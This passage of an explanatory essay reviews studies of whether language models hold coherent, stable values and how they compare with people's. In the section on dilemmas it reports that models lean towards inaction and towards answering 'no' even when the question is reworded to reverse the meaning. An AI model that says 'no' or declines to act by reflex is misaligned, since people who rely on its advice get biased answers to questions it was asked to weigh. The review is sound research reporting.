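| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome, even saving 1,000 people, did not detectably improve the models' work compared with a prompt with nothing at stake. A plea for effort did improve it, so the models had not already been doing their best.

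Zhou and Ackerman infer that these rankings are not desires of the kind that motivate animals. Their experiment does show that a ranking does not necessarily work as an incentive. But a conscientious translator might work equally carefully whichever charity received the prize, and still think one charity was better. Models also did worse work when the sponsor planned something harmful, which shows that they sometimes respond to consequences, though the researchers picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Preferences may affect what a model selects or recommends more than how hard it works. This fits earlier research by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

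### Dilemmas in different words

Tests with moral dilemmas have found much less consistency. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. They first repeated a study by Takemoto on Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

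The reversal exposed a flaw in the original data. In about three quarters of the scenarios that contrasted ages, Case 1 spared the old, so a model that always picked Case 1 would seem to favour old people even if it ignored the text. Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each feature appeared equally often in either position, then tried 16 formats that varied details such as labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the four models in this test, gave the same answer in all 16 formats only 12.61% of the time.

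That standard is demanding, since one changed answer in 16 counts as failure. The rates for each type of choice are more informative. In scenarios that differed in only one feature, the 70B model's answers changed in 16% of comparisons when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. A model with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman still has to pick one, and the label may determine which. A model that always saved the woman would be more consistent but arguably worse, so we should want some of these answers to be unstable.

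*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a problem. In its first study, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the other dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

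A "no" to "Should I do it?" could reflect a preference for inaction or for the word "no". In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers separated the two by rewording the questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting. Most models leaned towards "no" under either wording, so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. People did not show this bias. Both of the models' biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday quarrels from Reddit. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no", whether the word signalled agreement or disagreement.

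Both biases probably come from post-training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version with only pre-training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that developers cannot detect such biases just by asking people how much they like a model's responses. A rater who sees one sensible "no" cannot know that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

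In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models on four scenarios, using three prompts for each of three ethical theories, and translated the answers into formal logic to find contradictions. Across all four scenarios, the contradiction rate was 25% for prompts about duty and 22% for utilitarian ones. The highest rate, 78%, came from only nine pairs of answers, seven of which conflicted. These were responses to duty prompts about one scenario, lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death.

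The prompts also differed in content as well as wording. One described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A thoughtful adviser might reasonably answer them differently. In Nokhiz and colleagues' example, the verdict depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Those answers differ in emphasis but don't clearly contradict each other.

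### Why stable rankings and unstable verdicts can coexist

Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of test treat wording differently. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, which cancels any bias towards the first or second option. Tests of dilemmas are designed to detect such biases. Researchers also choose dilemmas because the options are closely matched, whereas two outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 often differ widely.

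Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured both effects in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. To find each model's stance without a yes/no question, he had it rate the two courses of action separately, on several scales and in several wordings. This gave a score from −1 (firmly for following a moral rule) to +1 (firmly for the greater good). The score typically varied by only about 0.14 between equivalent wordings, and it agreed well with the decisions the models stated in free text.

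Forced yes/no answers were much less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the maximum, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards whichever option came last. The newest models still had this problem. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias when Huang reversed yes/no questions, but with neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed.

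Huang describes a forced choice with a simple equation. The probability that a model endorses the greater-good option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where θ is its stance, *m* is the push from the wording, which can go either way, and *s* is how gradually the choice switches. Take *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1 as an illustration. A model with a firm stance of 0.8 endorses the option more than 99% of the time under either wording. A model with a stance of 0.1 endorses it 98% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. It has the same slight preference throughout, but the wording is stronger than the preference.

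The two kinds of result also need not match because a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring them about. A person can prefer that five people live rather than one, and still refuse to kill the one to save the five. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that such moral constraints are awkward to represent as utilities. So the models' preference for inaction is not in itself inconsistent, and many people would defend some version of it. The version Cheung and colleagues found is harder to defend because, according to Dolan, the models favoured inaction even when acting broke no moral rule. Answering "no" to both a question and its opposite, however, is clearly inconsistent.

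Removing such inconsistencies would make a model's advice more dependable, but it could also make the model apply a bad value more consistently. If GPT-4o did value an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one, it could do so in every language and wording, without circular preferences.

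## Do AI models agree with one another and with people?

Two models could each have coherent preferences and still disagree about everything, so Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility functions they had fitted to different models. They found that the utility functions of more capable models were more alike, a pattern they call utility convergence.

### Agreement among models

Each model's utilities for the 500 outcomes form a list of 500 numbers. To compare two lists *u* and *v*, the researchers used cosine similarity:

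cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ*uᵢ*² × √Σ*vᵢ*²).

The result is 1 when the lists are proportional, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the negative of the other. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1. A second model that gives them 2, 0 and −2 has a similarity of 1 to the first, because only relative sizes matter. A third that gives them 1, −1 and 0 ranks the same outcome highest but swaps the other two, and its similarity to the first is 0.5.

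The researchers ordered 21 models by MMLU score, from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4o, and found that the similarity between models' fitted utilities rose with the score. Part of this rise would appear even if the models' values did not change with capability. Weak models answer less coherently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, which makes them look less alike. If two models had identical underlying preferences but half the variation in each model's fitted utilities were noise, their similarity would be about 0.5.

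Many of the comparisons between outcomes are easy, which also raises the similarity between models. But most models had similar preferences on contested questions too, including 150 proposals for US policy such as abolishing the federal death penalty. The researchers connect this with earlier reports that models lean left.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report almost perfect agreement among ten models, five from US companies and five from Chinese ones. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write possible responses. Each response expresses one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition, power or benevolence. In one case, a separated mother is upset that her son's father will introduce his new girlfriend to the boy without consulting her. The possible responses include proposing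 a meeting to revisit their agreement and insisting on being consulted in future.

Every question offered four responses, and a model's profile is how often it chose each value. The correlation between any two models' profiles was 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the same questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast arises partly because the models answered far more questions than the people did. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, while each person answered about 110. If someone chooses a value 10% of the time, 110 answers estimate that share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for 15,000 answers. If two people had identical values, and their true shares typically varied by 3 points from one value to the next, the noise would be as large as the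 real differences, and we should expect their measured shares to have a correlation of only about 0.5. People surely do differ in their values, and noise alone probably wouldn't produce a correlation of −0.79. Still, a fairer comparison would score each model on 110 questions as well.

Models with the same profile can still reach different verdicts. If one model picks security in the first dilemma and benevolence in the second, and another does the reverse, they have the same profile but disagree on both dilemmas. The average person's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, perhaps because some options were ones that hardly anyone would recommend, and people and models both avoided them. The values that models claimed on a standard questionnaire correlated only weakly with their choices in the dilemmas (0.32), and people were not much more consistent (0.41).

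Models disagree far more when researchers design requests to bring out disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used models to write over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve leading models gave free-form replies, and each reply was then scored from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

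On more than 220,000 requests, at least two of the twelve models differed significantly. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so one such difference is easy to find, but on more than 70,000 requests the disagreement involved most of the models. Tendencies also varied by company, with Claude models favouring ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Models can evidently share broad priorities and still disagree on many particular requests.

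### Agreement with people

Studies disagree on whether more capable models also come closer to human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on self-driving-car dilemmas and compared their answers with those from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries. For each of nine features, such as age or crossing the road illegally, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the chance that a model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for people, and the straight-line distance *D* between the two lists measures how far the model's judgments are from people's.

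Distance fell as size *S* rose, where size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10.

Making a model ten times larger cuts the distance by about 21% (a factor of 10^−0.10), and making it a thousand times larger cuts it by about half. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, so by this formula the largest model's distance would be about 44% of the smallest's. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto used estimates for proprietary models because companies don't publish their sizes.

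Here too, a model can move closer to people without changing its values. A model that answers at random shows no preferences in the test, so its results will differ from those of people, who do have preferences. A model that favours "Case 1" can seem to have preferences it lacks, as Oh and Demberg showed with data from Takemoto's earlier study. The new study generated its scenarios by the same method. Larger models may therefore look more human partly because they follow the question more reliably.

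Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 vignettes, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative US sample. The vignettes come from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

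On average, models judged offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly than people did, and offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

| | Takemoto | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whom should the car spare? | How wrong is this behaviour? |
| Human sample | Online participants, mostly Western | Representative US sample |
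| What varied between models | Number of parameters | Size and generation within each company |
| Evidence for the trend | A curve fitted to 75 configurations | The positions of 21 models on a plot |

Both could be right. Larger models might be more like people in preferring to save five lives over one, but less like Americans in how harshly they judge a girl for disobeying her father. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar split in decisions about scarce resources, where models may match people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. Size and release date may also have different effects. Takemoto found that release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a change over time would be hard to detect.

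Takemoto's trend is better supported than Kirgis's. Kirgis reads the trend by eye from a plot that reduces the ratings to two dimensions, which can distort distances. Kirgis calls the results preliminary and would like more questions and more human samples.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also places models some way from people. It scored 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most of the leading models were closest to a human type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, which fits only 10.5% of respondents. Among the models listed individually, closed models were on average 0.984 from the global human mean and open ones 0.752, compared with an average human-to-human distance of 0.527. Distances varied widely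 between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.505, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608, and Hunyuan 7B, a small Chinese model, at only 0.410.

Huang and colleagues found that the average model's profile correlates at 0.99 with the average person's. Models can still be far from people because correlation ignores scale. If people score 1, 2 and 3 on three values and a model scores 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but the distance is large. In the study, models differed from people mainly in the size of their scores.

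That can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also disagree about what models value. Stimulation ranked first for most of the closed models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list, but most of the models in Huang's study showed little preference for it on the questionnaire. A model's measured values evidently depend a good deal on which questions researchers ask and how they infer values from the answers.

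Models and people may give different reasons for the same verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another (88.1%).

The reasons differed most in cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. People most often classified the excuse as irrelevant (37.9%), while these three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators thought the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. A model that reasons this way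 could misjudge a new case in which something is wrong but irrelevant.

For everyday wrongs, the annotators and models could select several moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that both sides chose, divided by the number that either chose. It averaged 0.42 between people, 0.35 between people and models, and 0.69 between the three leading models. So people agreed with models about reasons only slightly less than they agreed with each other, while the models agreed with each other much more than people did. The study had only five annotators, all with similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

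### What could explain the convergence

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' values converge because developers train the models on overlapping text, but they did not test this. Similar post-training or better reasoning could also cause the convergence. The cause matters because, as the jury theorem shows, agreement from a shared source is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

Some evidence does point to pre-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models from four families, with and without post-training. Models with only pre-training already distinguished care, loyalty and the other foundations in a way that matched people's labels of Reddit posts. Post-training changed only parts of this structure. Training on shared text may therefore give models similar moral concepts, though having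 a concept of loyalty doesn't settle how much loyalty should count.

Pre-training can also leave lasting differences between models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. They built some from Llama and others from Gemma, then trained them all on the same human preferences. The Llama-based models still favoured words about individual achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships.

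When asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama chat models leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma ones towards "love". This difference generally grew with model size, which is the opposite of convergence. But a one-word answer to such a vague question is very different from a moral judgment, and the two families could still agree on most moral dilemmas.

The best evidence that post-training shapes values comes from experiments that start with the same model and vary the training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed and that of support for immigration rose by 0.15.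 Later training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed little, because both kinds of answer expressed similar values.

The researchers think that models trained on WildChat learn to be neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, companies that train different models on the same chatbot's output could unintentionally give them similar views.

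However, post-training pushes models in the same direction only some of the time. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that it raised the share of neutral political answers in all three families tested, from 3% to 22% in Gemma, from 0% to 11% in Llama and from 5% to 16% in Qwen. Models that decline to take sides will look more alike whatever else they have learned. But *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to do the reverse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that post-training made each model's own answers less varied but moved different families in different directions.

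There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning. Takemoto found that models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem before answering, made judgments closer to people's. By the study's fitted equation, the distance is about 20% smaller with reasoning for a model with 10 billion parameters and 9% smaller for one with 100 billion. But the comparison includes reasoning models that were trained separately, so other differences in training may contribute.

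*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows that comparisons between models can be unreliable. OpenAI's reasoning models chose more often than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. But GPT-4o's rate fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and nominally the same model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off within each of four models. Reasoning shifted the values of all four, most consistently towards the human reference in the models with post-training. This might also bring models closer together, but the study compared them with people rather than with one another.

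To separate the three explanations, researchers would need models trained on different bodies of text, perhaps from different languages or centuries. They could give some of these models the same post-training and others different post-training, then measure how similar the models' values are with reasoning on and off. If the values became more similar only after the same post-training, post-training would be the likely cause. If reasoning made them more similar regardless of training, the case that better reasoning causes the agreement would be much stronger.

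Outside researchers can't run even a rough version of this test on the leading commercial models, because companies rarely disclose their training data. Researchers could compare open models before post-training to see whether their values are already similar, but models at that stage often fail to answer the question, which is why Takemoto mostly left them out.
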